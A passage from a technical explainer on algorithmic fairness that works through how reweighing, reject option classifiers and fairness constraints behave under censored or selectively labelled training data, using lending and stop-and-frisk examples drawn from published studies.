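Statistical parity and equal opportunity both improve as θ rises to 0.6. At that point the true positive rates are practically equal, but the selection rates are still 10 points apart. Closing the gap in selection rates makes the true positive rate of the advantaged group about 11 points lower than that of the disadvantaged group.

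In the simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, reweighing had a similar effect on the decision tree, whose miss rates were almost equal across groups beforehand. In the healthcare comparison, the reject option classifier strongly reduced the equal opportunity gap on non-medical data but slightly increased the equalized odds gap in percentage terms. The difference in true positive rates shrank, but the difference in false positive rates evidently grew.

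The last column of the table gets worse throughout, as the gap between the groups grows from 12.5 to 26.7 points. The lower threshold for the disadvantaged group lets in applicants who are less likely to have a positive label, and the higher threshold for the advantaged group keeps out its least certain applicants. In lending, approved customers from the disadvantaged group then default more often than those from the other group, as in the credit study. The study's figure of 264% for the reject option classifier is an average of percentage changes, so data sets where the gap was tiny to begin with may account for much of it. But the gap also grew on average under the other seven methods.

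Reweighing can also damage calibration. If the recorded labels are correct, it makes the scores too high for one group and too low for the other. The reject option classifier does not change the scores.

### Who gains and who loses

A gap can close because one group does better or because the other does worse, and a benchmark that reports only the gap doesn't show which happened. Ionescu and colleagues counted errors by group in their medical simulations. In one simulation, the minority was again 20% of the population, and 7% of the minority had the condition, compared with 10% of the majority. Reweighing a logistic regression lowered the minority's miss rate by 11.2 percentage points and raised the majority's by only 2.0.

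In numbers of people, the two changes almost cancel out, because the majority is four times as large and has the condition more often. In a population of 10,000, reweighing would lead to about 16 fewer missed cases in the minority and about 16 more in the majority. When the minority had the higher rate of the condition, 13.5%, reweighing led to about 16 more missed cases in the minority and about 17 fewer in the majority, so the total again hardly changed.

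Reweighing also affects people without the condition. In the set-up where the minority had the lower rate, it produced 167 more positive predictions per 10,000 minority members, of which about 78 were correct and 89 were false alarms. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what follows a positive prediction, since an unnecessary conversation with a nurse does less harm than an unnecessary operation.

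The reject option classifier redistributes decisions less evenly when the groups differ in size. In the example with 1,000 applicants, it reaches parity at θ = 0.65. At that setting, it refuses about 69 advantaged applicants with a positive label whom the ordinary cut-off would have accepted, and accepts only about 13 additional disadvantaged applicants with a positive label. With the most accurate thresholds for parity, these numbers would be 25 and 18.

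When a lender lowers the threshold for young customers, those who repay gain access to loans, and the lender bears the cost of additional defaults. But *Fairness in Credit Scoring* warns that lending to people who can't repay may leave them worse off and widen the financial gap between groups. It therefore prefers equal error rates to equal selection rates as the goal for lenders. Its experiments count a default only as a loss to the lender, so they don't measure the harm to the borrower.

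## What does a censored training set do to a fairness guarantee?

The lending experiments above covered only past borrowers. How far fairness among borrowers extends to all applicants depends on what determined who got a loan.

### Three kinds of censoring

Write X for a person's recorded features, and Z = 1 for a person who is in the training data with a label. Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, classified selection by what a person's chance of inclusion depends on. With the group added, three cases matter for fairness:

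| Inclusion depends on | Loan example | What stays valid |
|---|---|---|
| Group and label only | A lender gives a small trial loan to everyone who applies. It later deletes, at random, half of the files on men who repaid and three quarters of the files on women who repaid. | The distribution of features among people with the same group and label |
| Recorded features and group | A scorecard approves applicants by income and credit history, with a different cut-off for each group. The lender keeps all of this on file. | The posterior probability, given features and group |
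| Unrecorded information as well | A loan officer approves applicants after an interview and keeps no notes. | Neither, in general |

When inclusion depends only on group and label, the remaining files on women who repaid are a random sample of all women who repaid. True and false positive rates are therefore the same in the training data as in the target population, so a classifier that satisfies equalized odds in one also satisfies it in the other. Selection rates, however, differ. Suppose 80% of both sexes repaid, and a classifier accepts 80% of the people who repay and 20% of those who default. It accepts 68% of all men and 68% of all women. In the remaining files, only 67% of men and 50% of women repaid, so the classifier accepts 60% of the men and 50% of the women. It satisfies statistical parity among all applicants but appears to miss it by 10 points in the training data.

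If inclusion in the training set depends only on the group, as when the lender loses half of its files on women at random, every rate within a group stays correct. Under-representation that also depends on the label is harder to handle, but an equal opportunity constraint can help. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) describes Blum and Stangl's proof that training with this constraint can recover the most accurate classifier for the original population, even from extremely biased data. The proof assumes a simplified distribution and limits on the amount of bias.

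When a scorecard uses only recorded features to decide, two applicants with the same features and the same group have the same chance of approval, whether or not they would repay. Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues (2020) analysed such cases in *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* using causal graphs, diagrams whose arrows show which variables influence which. They proved that a developer can still estimate the posterior probability of repayment from the approved cases. However, the developer can't estimate the distribution of features among all applicants from those cases alone. For example, borrowers have higher incomes than applicants, but a developer with data only on borrowers can't tell how much higher.

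Censoring leaves the posterior probability unchanged only under some conditions. Every kind of applicant must have some chance of approval. A strict cut-off breaks this condition because nobody below it ever got a loan, so the model has to extrapolate for those people. The model may also need the applicant's group as an input. Without it, the model blends the repayment rates of men and women, whose proportions can differ between borrowers and applicants.

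The effect of selection also depends on the learner. Zadrozny argued that selection on features does not affect logistic regression if it has enough data, although this holds only if its formula fits the true relationship. Selection does affect naive Bayes, because it distorts the feature distributions that naive Bayes estimates separately. In an experiment on Census Income, Zadrozny made people under 30 nine times as likely as older people to enter the training data. As the training set grew, the extra error of logistic regression shrank, while the error of naive Bayes rose. The decision tree did well, contrary to the theory.

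Unrecorded information can distort the posterior probability itself. If a loan officer prefers applicants whose families would help with missed payments, such families will be more common among borrowers than among applicants, even when their files are identical. Estimates based on borrowers' records will then overstate how likely an applicant is to repay. Goel and colleagues found that the estimate remains valid if the unrecorded information affects repayment only through recorded features. Giving the officer an algorithm's recommendation doesn't change either result.

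*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem in bail decisions. A defendant who can't raise the amount a judge sets may stay in jail until trial, so nobody learns what that defendant would have done if released. Having relatives with money helps determine whose outcome appears in the data, but the court's files may not record it.

### Equal among borrowers, unequal among applicants

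An example shows how selection on recorded features affects statistical parity. Suppose a lender scored all its applicants and approved the top 80% of the advantaged group and the top 40% of the disadvantaged group. It then trains a new model on these borrowers and sets a threshold for each group so that the model accepts 60% of each group's past borrowers. Suppose also that the new model ranks applicants in the same order as the old score.

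| | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved in the past | 80% | 40% | 0.5 |
| Past borrowers the new model accepts | 60% | 60% | 1.0 |
| All applicants the new model accepts | 48% | 24% | 0.5 |

The top 60% of the top 80% is 48% of the group, and the top 60% of the top 40% is 24%. A classifier that satisfies parity perfectly on the lender's records therefore has a 24-point gap among applicants and fails the four-fifths rule. If the lender accepts a share r of past borrowers in each group, it accepts 0.8r and 0.4r of all applicants, so the ratio stays at its old value of 0.5 for any r.

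In practice, a new model would rank some people differently and accept some who were refused under the old score. If it accepts 10% of previously refused applicants in both groups, the selection rates become 50% and 30%, and the ratio rises to 0.6. If the share stays equal across groups, parity returns only when it reaches 60%, the acceptance rate for past borrowers, at which point the old decision has no bearing on the new one.

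This can happen even if the lender isn't prejudiced. The arithmetic is the same whether the approval rates of 80% and 40% come from separate cut-offs or from one cut-off applied to groups with different incomes. Goel and colleagues likewise show, without assuming that past decisions were fair or unfair, that selection rates in censored data differ from those in the population.

If the lender kept the applications it refused, it can discover this gap by running the new model on all past applicants and counting how many it selects from each group. This works because selection rates do not depend on labels. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) leaves statistical parity out of its analysis of missing outcomes for the same reason. The lender cannot make this check if it discarded the refused applications, as in many public credit data sets.

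### Residual unfairness

Equal opportunity depends on labels, so keeping the applications is not enough to check it. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, worked out when a classifier that satisfies equal opportunity on censored data violates it in the target population. They use Z = 1 for the training data and T = 1 for people in the target population. If the target population is all applicants, T is 1 for everyone. They measure the violation by the "inequity of opportunity":

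ε = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = a, T = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = d, T = 1)

This is the difference between the two groups' true positive rates in the target population. A positive value means that the classifier treats the disadvantaged group worse. Each classifier in the study has a separate threshold for each group, which the developer chose to make the true positive rates equal in the training data.

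Consider the people in group s who have a positive label. Let F_s(c | Z = 1) be the share of them who score at or below a cut-off c in the training data, and F_s(c | T = 1) the same share in the target population. With a threshold of c, these shares are the rates at which the classifier misses people who would repay. The training data misstate the miss rate by

Δ_s(c) = F_s(c | Z = 1) − F_s(c | T = 1)

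Proposition 1 is that ε = Δ_a(c_a) − Δ_d(c_d), where c_a and c_d are the two thresholds. Inequity of opportunity, ε, is the disadvantaged group's true miss rate minus the advantaged group's. After the adjustment, the two groups' miss rates in the training data are equal, so they cancel and leave only the difference between the two measurement errors.

Suppose the scores of the earlier lender, which approved 80% of the advantaged group and 40% of the disadvantaged group, are correct repayment probabilities, spread evenly from 0% to 100% in both groups. Its old cut-offs were then 20% and 60%, and among applicants who would repay, 96% of the advantaged group and 64% of the disadvantaged group got a loan. The lender now chooses new cut-offs that accept 75% of the borrowers who repaid in each group, which are 53% and 72%.

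| | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate among past borrowers | 25% | 25% |
| Miss rate among all applicants | 28% | 52% |
| Δ | −3 points | −27 points |

The inequity of opportunity is −3 − (−27) = 24 points. Among all applicants who would repay, the classifier accepts 72% of the advantaged group and 48% of the disadvantaged group.

Suppose that, among people with a positive label, the training data contain lower scores than the target population in the advantaged group and higher scores in the disadvantaged group. Proposition 2 shows that no classifier adjusted on these data then favours the disadvantaged group, and at least one strictly disadvantages it. Kallus and Zhou call this pattern "disparate benefit of the doubt", because the lender went further down the range of scores among creditworthy applicants in the advantaged group than in the disadvantaged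 group.

They concede that this condition is probably too strong for lending. A lender that wants to be repaid prefers high scores in both groups, so borrowers in both score higher than applicants as a whole. Proposition 4 covers this case and requires only a range of scores in which Δ_a at any cut-off is greater than Δ_d at any other. If both thresholds lie within this range, the classifier disadvantages the disadvantaged group. In the example, the range runs from 20% to 96%, which includes almost any pair of thresholds the lender would choose.

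Kallus and Zhou also simulated 100,000 loan applicants with two features, the number of bank accounts and the number of late payments. An applicant's chance of past approval followed the same formula as the chance of repayment. Even so, when they adjusted classifiers to give the groups equal true positive rates on the approved cases, every classifier with a rate between 58% and 95% disadvantaged the group with more late payments and fewer accounts.

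The group that censoring harms can depend on which feature drives the selection. Kallus and Zhou removed the tenth of credit card holders with the lowest incomes from a dataset. Adjusted classifiers then disadvantaged people below the median age of about 32 across a wide range of thresholds. When they instead removed the tenth with the lowest income per dependent, the classifiers disadvantaged the older half. Older people earned more on average but had larger households. A developer who knows only that past decisions censored the data therefore can't tell which group the censoring harms.

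The same analysis applies to people with a negative label, where differences in past scrutiny lead to unequal false positive rates. Either problem alone breaks equalized odds. Kallus and Zhou also prove that inclusion that depends only on group causes no residual unfairness. Their theorems concern equal opportunity and equalized odds, and their classifiers use the thresholds of Hardt and colleagues. They did not test reweighing or the reject option classifier.

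### The stop-and-frisk study

To see whether residual unfairness arises in real data, Kallus and Zhou used records from New York City's Stop, Question and Frisk programme, in which police stopped and sometimes searched pedestrians. The records cover only people whom officers stopped. Kallus and Zhou trained a logistic regression to predict whether someone suspected of carrying a weapon was innocent, and considered using it to decide whom to stop across the whole city. Innocence is the positive label, so a false negative is an innocent person whom the police target.

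They adjusted the classifier on the stop records, once for equal opportunity and once for equalized odds. They then estimated its error rates in the city by weighting the stops to match the distribution of residents across precincts and racial groups. The table shows the share of innocent people targeted.

| Group | Equal opportunity, stop data | Equal opportunity, city | Equalized odds, stop data | Equalized odds, city |
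|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% | 14% | 15% |
| Black | 11% | 14% | 14% | 17% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% | 14% | 19% |
| Other | 11% | 16% | 14% | 17% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% | 14% | 22% |

The rates were equal in the stop data by construction. In the city, the first classifier was almost twice as likely to target an innocent white Hispanic person as an innocent white person. The equalized odds version had smaller gaps, but it missed 22% of white people with weapons and 12% of white Hispanic people with weapons, although both rates were 20% in the stop data.

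The city figures are estimates that depend on a strong assumption. Besides precinct and race, the model's features include sex and 30 indicators of why the officer was suspicious. Kallus and Zhou assume that these features have the same distribution among all residents of a given race and precinct as among those the police stopped. But an average resident probably looks less suspicious than someone an officer chose to stop. The study shows that equal rates in the stop data can hide large differences elsewhere, but the exact sizes of those differences are uncertain.

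### Bias reversal

In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2019) appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They use the term "bias reversal" for a result in their model: the more biased the past decision-maker was against a group, the more the trained algorithm favours that group.

In the model, the outcome is known only for people whom the decision-maker selected, and the decision-maker sees useful information that the records leave out. The decision-maker also applies a different cut-off to one group, which economists call taste-based discrimination. For example, a biased hiring manager estimates every applicant's productivity correctly but demands a higher level from Black applicants. Those who are hired anyway tend to be especially strong on the qualities that the manager saw but the records omit. An algorithm trained on employees' records attributes their good performance to their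 recorded features and group, so it overestimates the productivity of all Black applicants with similar records.

Suppose a group of disadvantaged loan applicants have identical files. Half have families who would help with payments, and 90% of them would repay. The other half have no such help, and 50% of them would repay. The loan officer learns about the family in an interview. If the officer requires at least a 40% chance of repayment, he or she approves everyone. With a harsher cut-off of 60%, the officer approves only the half with family support. The table shows what a model would learn about applicants with this file under each cut-off, depending on the label it predicts.

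| Label the model predicts | Officer's cut-off 40% | Officer's cut-off 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment, among approved applicants only | 70% | 90% |
| Approval, among all applicants | 100% | 50% |
| Repayment, with refused applicants counted as defaulters | 70% | 45% |

In the first row, harsher treatment raises the prediction. If the lender accepts anyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 80%, it refuses everyone with this file when the training data came from the lenient officer and accepts them all when it came from the harsh one. Rambachan and Roth stress that the prediction becomes more favourable as it becomes less accurate. Only 70% of these people will repay, so a lender that accepts them will have more defaults than it expects.

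In the other two rows, harsher treatment lowers the prediction, and the algorithm inherits the bias. Rambachan and Roth prove this for both labels. The second row matches the hiring data Kamiran and Calders had in mind, where the label is the employer's decision. The third describes a lender that fills in missing outcomes by assuming the applicants would have defaulted.

Rambachan and Roth illustrated the theorem with over 350,000 searches from the same New York programme, made from 2008 to 2013. They treated the officer's stated reason for the stop as the information missing from the records. To simulate different degrees of police bias, they deleted the results of half the searches and varied the share of Black people among the remaining searches from 80% to 95%. As the simulated bias grew, a model that predicted contraband placed fewer Black people in the riskier half, while a model that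 predicted the search itself placed more of them there. The simulation assumes this form of bias, so it doesn't show that real officers behaved this way.

Bias reversal means that the algorithm treats the disadvantaged group better than it would have if the past decision-maker had been less biased. That group may still fare worse than the other.

### Why the two conclusions differ

Both papers start from the idea that people who pass a harsher screen are, on average, stronger than their group as a whole. They draw opposite conclusions mainly because they study different decision rules. Rambachan and Roth apply a fixed cut-off without any fairness adjustment, so a group that looks stronger gets more acceptances. Kallus and Zhou set each group's threshold from that group's own records. When those records look stronger, the threshold rises and the classifier rejects ordinary members of the group.

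The lender with evenly spread scores can use a single cut-off of 60%, because its scores are correct. This accepts 40% of all applicants in each group, which is exact parity. Among past borrowers, the same cut-off accepts 50% of the advantaged group and 100% of the disadvantaged group. A developer who checks only past borrowers would see a 50-point gap in favour of the disadvantaged group and might "correct" it, which would create a disparity among all applicants where there was none.

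Tuned thresholds can also cancel bias reversal. If censoring inflates all of a group's predicted probabilities without changing their order, a threshold set to accept a fixed share of the group's past borrowers rises to match, so the lender accepts the same people as before.

The other major difference is whether the screen used unrecorded information. If it didn't, the posterior probability among approved applicants is correct however harsh the screen was, and bias reversal disappears. Kallus and Zhou's propositions hold for any score, but Kallus and Zhou assume that selection depends only on recorded features and group when they interpret the scores as true probabilities and when they estimate rates in the city. This assumption suits an automated scorecard better than a loan officer who interviews applicants. The censored data can't be used to check it, because any other information that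 affected selection is missing from the records.

The effect also depends on the form of the prejudice. In the loan example, if the officer had refused half of the disadvantaged applicants at random, the borrowers would still have repaid at a rate of 70%, and the prediction wouldn't have changed. Rambachan and Roth prove that bias reversal survives some random error in the decision-maker's judgement, but they expect that other kinds of discrimination, such as stereotyping or less reliable assessments of one group, could give different results. They also assume that the recorded outcomes are accurate and, in their main model, that the algorithm uses group membership. If it doesn't, the effect can be in either direction, because the algorithm blends the two groups' records.

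### What an audit of approved cases misses

Outcomes that exist only for people selected by a past decision are usually called "selective labels", and later work on them has examined how misleading an audit of approved cases can be. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) used 7,414 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which funded 44.9% of them. Applicants from disadvantaged regions submitted 21.7% of all applications and 19.7% of the funded ones, so the bank funded about 41% of their applications and 46% of everyone else's.

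Nobody knows whether unfunded applicants would have defaulted, so Coston and colleagues generated artificial funding decisions and defaults from models fitted to part of the real data. This let them compare an audit of funded applicants with an audit of all applicants. Auditing only funded applicants underestimated the gap in predicted risk between regions for every method tested. It also overestimated the accuracy of models trained only on funded loans. An audit can therefore mislead even when funding rates differ only modestly. But the artificial defaults depended only on recorded features, so the experiment leaves out the distortion that an interviewer's private knowledge would add.

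An audit can also be uninformative. Valdrighi and colleagues point out that if a lender calculates the true positive rate only among people its current policy accepted, the rate is 100% in every group, because everyone counted was accepted. The gap between groups is therefore always zero, no matter how many creditworthy applicants the policy refuses. They also prove that a zero gap among accepted people does not guarantee equal accuracy or equal rates of qualification in the whole population.

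Without any assumption about how selection worked, the missing outcomes leave a range of possible accuracy for each group, and the range is wider if the lender rejected a larger share of its applicants. Suppose the lender that approved 80% of the advantaged group and 40% of the disadvantaged group has a new classifier that is right about 80% of past borrowers in both groups. In the advantaged group, the known cases contribute 64 percentage points of accuracy and the 20% with missing outcomes could add anything from 0 to 20, so accuracy is between 64% and 84%. The same calculation for the disadvantaged group gives a range of 32% to 92%.

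Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show that some conclusions are still possible when everyone's features are known but some outcomes are missing. They measure fairness by statistical parity. An algorithm is efficient if no alternative improves accuracy for one group or narrows the statistical parity gap without making something else worse. They show that some algorithms are inefficient whatever the missing outcomes are. For these, they construct one replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair under every possible set of missing outcomes. To estimate the full trade-off between accuracy and fairness, they have to assume that selection depended only on recorded features and that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval.

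## Which kinds of censoring can each method undo?

Reweighing and the reject option classifier both multiply each group's odds of a positive label by a single number, so either method can undo censoring only if the censoring did the same. Among people with the same features X and group S, Bayes' theorem gives

recorded odds = true odds × P(kept | Y = 1, X, S) / P(kept | Y = 0, X, S)

The fraction compares the chance that someone with a positive label stays in the data with the chance for someone with a negative label. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) proves that if censoring depends only on group and label, the fraction is the same for everyone in a group. If censoring depends only on group and recorded features, the two chances are equal and the fraction is 1. If it depends partly on unrecorded information, the fraction can vary between applicants.

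### Positives lost at random

Suppose a lender gives a trial loan to everyone in two groups of 5,000, and half of each group repays. The lender keeps all its files on the advantaged group, but loses a random 60% of the files on disadvantaged borrowers who repaid.

| Group | Repaid | Defaulted | Recorded base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged | 2,500 | 2,500 | 50% |
| Disadvantaged | 1,000 | 2,500 | 28.6% |

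The loss multiplies the disadvantaged group's recorded odds of repaying by 0.4. An applicant from that group with an even chance of repaying has odds of 0.4 in the records, or a posterior probability of 0.4/1.4 = 0.286. For a model trained on these files, the correct thresholds are 0.286 for the disadvantaged group and 0.5 for the advantaged group.

Reweighing uses the overall odds in the files, 3,500/5,000 = 0.7. It multiplies the disadvantaged group's odds by 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 and the advantaged group's by 0.7, so their thresholds are 0.364 and 0.588. The first multiplier is 2.5 times the second, which is exactly the relative correction that a 60% loss requires. But both groups end up with a base rate that is too low, 41.2% instead of 50%, so an applicant from either group needs a true repayment probability of 58.8% to get a loan.

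A reject option classifier with θ = 0.714 gives the disadvantaged group the correct threshold of 0.286. It also raises the advantaged group's threshold to 0.714, although nothing was wrong with that group's files.

The table shows the consequences if true repayment probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100% in both groups. In cells with two numbers, the first is for the disadvantaged group.

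| Method | True probability required | Share of all applicants accepted | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 71.4%, 50% | 28.6%, 50% | 2.3 points |
| Correct thresholds | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 0 points |
| Reweighing | 58.8%, 58.8% | 41.2%, 41.2% | 0.8 points |
| Reject option, θ = 0.714 | 50%, 71.4% | 50%, 28.6% | 2.3 points |
| Reject option, θ = 0.664 | 55.8%, 66.4% | 44.2%, 33.6% | 1.5 points |
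| Reject option, θ = 0.613 | 61.3%, 61.3% | 38.7%, 38.7% | 1.3 points |

At θ = 0.714, the reject option classifier reverses the original gap between the groups without changing its size. At θ = 0.613, it treats both groups alike but is even stricter than reweighing. The lender can find the value 0.613 if it still has everyone's application forms.

Reweighing makes the relative correction automatically, however many files are missing. Even if almost all the files on disadvantaged borrowers who repaid were missing, the required probability would rise only to 66.7% and would still be the same for both groups. This may help explain why reweighing was among the more stable methods when Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023) removed people from training data in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*.

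A lender that knows the true base rate can also correct the level by changing the reweighed model's cut-off. Here, a cut-off of 41.2% instead of 50% restores the correct thresholds exactly. In general, the odds at the cut-off should equal the overall odds in the files divided by the true overall odds.

### Parity in the censored files

A developer who tunes for statistical parity on the surviving files would choose θ = 0.664. Among all applicants, that value produces a gap of about 11 points in favour of the disadvantaged group. Tuning overshoots because the correct classifier doesn't satisfy parity in the surviving files. It accepts 50% of the advantaged group in them but only 39.3% of the disadvantaged group, since the missing files mostly belonged to people with high scores.

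Favier and colleagues prove a general version of this result for average predicted probabilities. Suppose the true base rates are equal, and censoring removes more positives than negatives from one group but not from the other. If the features help predict the label in the affected group, even the true probabilities have different averages in the two groups in the surviving data. In the example, they average 50% in the advantaged group and 42.9% in the disadvantaged group.

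The AIF360 version of the reject option classifier can produce the correct thresholds, with a centre of 0.393 and a margin of 0.107. But if the developer chooses statistical parity as the measure, the search discards this setting because its gap in the files is 10.7 points, which exceeds the default limit of 5. If the developer chooses equal opportunity, the search allows the setting because the true positive rate is 75% in both groups. In this example, the search would end up within a few points of the correct thresholds.

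### Blum and Stangl's recovery results

In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl studied when a fairness constraint lets a learner recover the best classifier for the original population. They assume that this classifier accepts the same share of both groups. They also assume uniform noise, meaning that it is wrong about each person with the same probability η, whatever their features or group. Together these assumptions make the two groups' true base rates equal.

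Only the disadvantaged group's data are flawed. Each of that group's positives stays in the data with probability β_POS and each of its negatives with probability β_NEG. Each surviving positive then gets a negative label with probability ν. The learner has unlimited data and picks the classifier with the fewest errors on the flawed data, subject to the constraint.

The trial loans fit this model if the features divide each group of 5,000 into a safe half, of whom 70% repay, and a risky half, of whom 30% repay. The best classifier accepts the safe halves, and η is 0.3. After the loss of files, the disadvantaged group's safe half contains 700 people who repaid and 750 who defaulted, so an ordinary learner refuses everyone in that half.

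| Rule | Errors, advantaged | Errors, disadvantaged | Total errors | True positive rates (advantaged, disadvantaged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept both safe halves | 1,500 | 1,050 | 2,550 | 70%, 70% |
| Accept only the advantaged safe half | 1,500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 70%, 0% |
| Refuse everyone | 2,500 | 1,000 | 3,500 | 0%, 0% |

An equal opportunity constraint rules out the second row, so training selects the best classifier. That classifier still satisfies the constraint in the files because losing positives at random leaves true positive rates unchanged. Under the constraint, a classifier that refuses the whole disadvantaged group must also refuse the whole advantaged group, which adds 1,000 errors.

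Statistical parity has no such protection. In the files, the best classifier accepts 50% of advantaged borrowers but only 41.4% of disadvantaged borrowers (1,450 of 3,500), so a learner that must satisfy parity in the files cannot select it.

For lost positives, equal opportunity leads to the best classifier when

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β_POS − η] > 0

where r is the disadvantaged group's share of the population. The left side is 0.19 in the example. Theorem 4.1 covers lost and mislabelled people together and has two conditions of this kind, one to stop the learner from refusing everyone and one to stop it from accepting everyone. If the disadvantaged group makes up at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third, both conditions hold for any loss or mislabelling short of 100%.

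Blum and Stangl compare four corrections:

| Correction | Lost positives | Mislabelled positives | Both problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity constraint | Recovers, under a condition | Recovers, under a condition | Recovers, under two conditions |
| Equalized odds constraint | Recovers, under a condition | Fails | Fails |
| Extra weight on the disadvantaged group's positives | Recovers | Recovers | Fails |
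| Statistical parity constraint | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Equalized odds fails with mislabelled positives because the best classifier accepts many of them, and each one it accepts counts as a false positive. Suppose the lender keeps every file but records a default for 60% of the disadvantaged borrowers who repaid. The best classifier's true positive rate is still 70% in both groups, but its recorded false positive rate is 30% in the advantaged group and 45% in the disadvantaged group.

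Even equal opportunity fails in this case, because refusing everyone produces 3,500 errors on the records, while accepting the safe halves produces 3,600. If the advantaged group had 10,000 members instead of 5,000, accepting the safe halves would produce fewer errors than refusing everyone, 5,100 compared with 6,000.

The last row of the table is too pessimistic about mislabelling. Wrong labels don't change anyone's features, so the best classifier still accepts half of each group in the records and satisfies parity there. Sharma and Amit Deshpande give a condition under which a parity constraint leads to the best classifier. With mislabelling alone, the main inequality in their condition is the same as for equal opportunity. The lost files in the example also meet the condition, but the best classifier has a parity gap of 8.6 points in those files, so Blum and Stangl's negative result still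 holds for lost positives.

### Re-weighting is not reweighing

The extra weights in the third row of the table come from a different method than Kamiran and Calders's reweighing. Blum and Stangl keep the advantaged group's weights unchanged and raise the weight of the disadvantaged group's positives until both groups have the same odds of a positive label. For the trial loans, that weight is 1/0.4 = 2.5, which brings the 1,000 surviving positives back to a weighted 2,500 and gives the correct thresholds of 0.286 and 0.5.

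Reweighing changes the weights of all four combinations of group and label. Disadvantaged borrowers who repaid get a weight of 1.44, advantaged borrowers who defaulted get 1.18, and the other two combinations get 0.82. Reweighing balances the groups at the overall repayment rate in the files, which the loss of files has lowered. Blum and Stangl's weights instead balance them at the advantaged group's rate. Their correction is right if the advantaged group's files are intact and the true base rates are equal.

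When positives are lost from the data, a weight of 1/β_POS gives the correct threshold whatever the distribution of scores. When positives are mislabelled, matching the odds may give the wrong threshold if scores are spread out. In the earlier example of an employer who rejected half of the suitable women, matching the odds gives a weight of 6, which sets the women's threshold at 0.143 instead of the correct 0.25.

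Neither kind of weighting works when a group has both problems and they cancel in the totals. Blum and Stangl's counterexample has a true base rate of 25%, no noise, β_POS = 1, β_NEG = 1/3 and ν = 1/2. For a disadvantaged group of 5,000, the numbers are:

| People in the disadvantaged group | True number | Recorded as positive | Recorded as negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 1,250 | 625 | 625 |
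| True negatives | 3,750 | 0 | 1,250 |

The records contain 625 positive labels among 2,500 people, which is again 25%. This matches the advantaged group, so every weight is 1 and reweighing changes nothing. The true positives' labels are split evenly, so accepting them and refusing them give the same training error. With slightly more mislabelling and a slight loss of positives, the learner refuses the whole group.

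An equal opportunity constraint still leads to the best classifier, because refusing the true positives in one group would mean refusing them in the other. A reject option classifier with any θ strictly between 0.5 and 1 would also accept the right people. But a developer who tuned θ for parity would probably not choose such a value, because in the records the classifier would then accept 50% of the disadvantaged group and 25% of the advantaged group.

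### Beyond uniform noise

Uniform noise makes recovery easier because nobody has a borderline score. In the version with safe and risky halves, everyone's true repayment probability is either 70% or 30%, so any threshold in between produces the best classifier. Reweighing requires 58.8% in both groups, so it gets every decision right even though that level is wrong. The reject option classifier also succeeds with any θ from 0.52 to just under 0.70, but at θ = 0.714 it refuses everyone in the advantaged group.

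When probabilities are spread evenly, an equal opportunity constraint does no better than reweighing. It forces the same true threshold on both groups, and the threshold with the fewest errors in the files is 58.8%. The constraint corrects the difference between the groups but, like reweighing, leaves the threshold too high.

Sharma and Deshpande extend the equal opportunity result in three ways. First, the noise can vary from person to person, as long as it never exceeds some limit below 50%. The same two conditions then guarantee recovery, with the limit replacing η.

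The second result covers any distribution of scores. It uses a "reject option" classifier in the original sense, one that abstains from uncertain cases. Suppose this classifier decides only when the true probability is at most 40% or at least 60%. The threshold of 58.8% falls between those values, so a learner with an equal opportunity constraint agrees with the classifier on every case it decides. The theorem requires the abstaining classifier to satisfy equal opportunity on the cases it decides in the original population.

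The third result also allows any family of classifiers, but it requires the best one to be robust, meaning that it stays the best when the posterior probabilities change slightly. If it stays the best under changes of up to 5%, positives must survive at between 95% and 105% of the rate for negatives. The group can lose most of its members as long as it loses positives and negatives at almost the same rate. The trial loans, where 40% of positives and all negatives survive, are far outside this range.

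### When base rates really differ

The same files could come from a lender that lost none. If the disadvantaged group had only 3,500 members and 1,000 of them repaid, reweighing would use the same thresholds of 0.364 and 0.588. But the scores would be correct, and the most accurate threshold would be 0.5 for both groups. With the scores from the example, reweighing would approve 384 more disadvantaged applicants than a threshold of 0.5 would, and 220 of them would default. It would also refuse 441 more advantaged applicants, of whom 240 would have repaid.

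Censoring and a real difference can also occur together. If 40% of the disadvantaged group and 50% of the advantaged group repay, and the lender again loses 60% of the files on disadvantaged borrowers who repaid, the correct relative adjustment is still 2.5. Reweighing uses 3.75 because it also removes the real difference.

In the medical simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, even when the groups were equal in size, the miss rate under logistic regression for the group with the higher true rate rose by 3.6 percentage points in one set-up and 5.3 in another.

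Nobody can tell from the records whether the lender lost files. Favier and colleagues prove that, for any recorded base rates strictly between 0% and 100%, some pattern of selection by group and label could have produced them from equal base rates. Label bias can sometimes be ruled out. If 60% of a group's positive labels have become negative, no recorded posterior probability of a positive label in that group can exceed 40%, so a high posterior limits how much of this mislabelling there can have been.

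In one of their invented data sets, all men with a doctorate have a positive label and all men with only a bachelor's degree have a negative one. Random mislabelling therefore can't have affected the men, and their true base rate is the recorded 71%. The women's recorded rate is 27%. Two thirds of women with a doctorate have a positive label, so at least two thirds of the women's positive labels must have survived, and their true base rate can be at most 27/0.667, or about 41%. Since this is below the men's 71%, label bias alone can't have produced these records from equal base rates.

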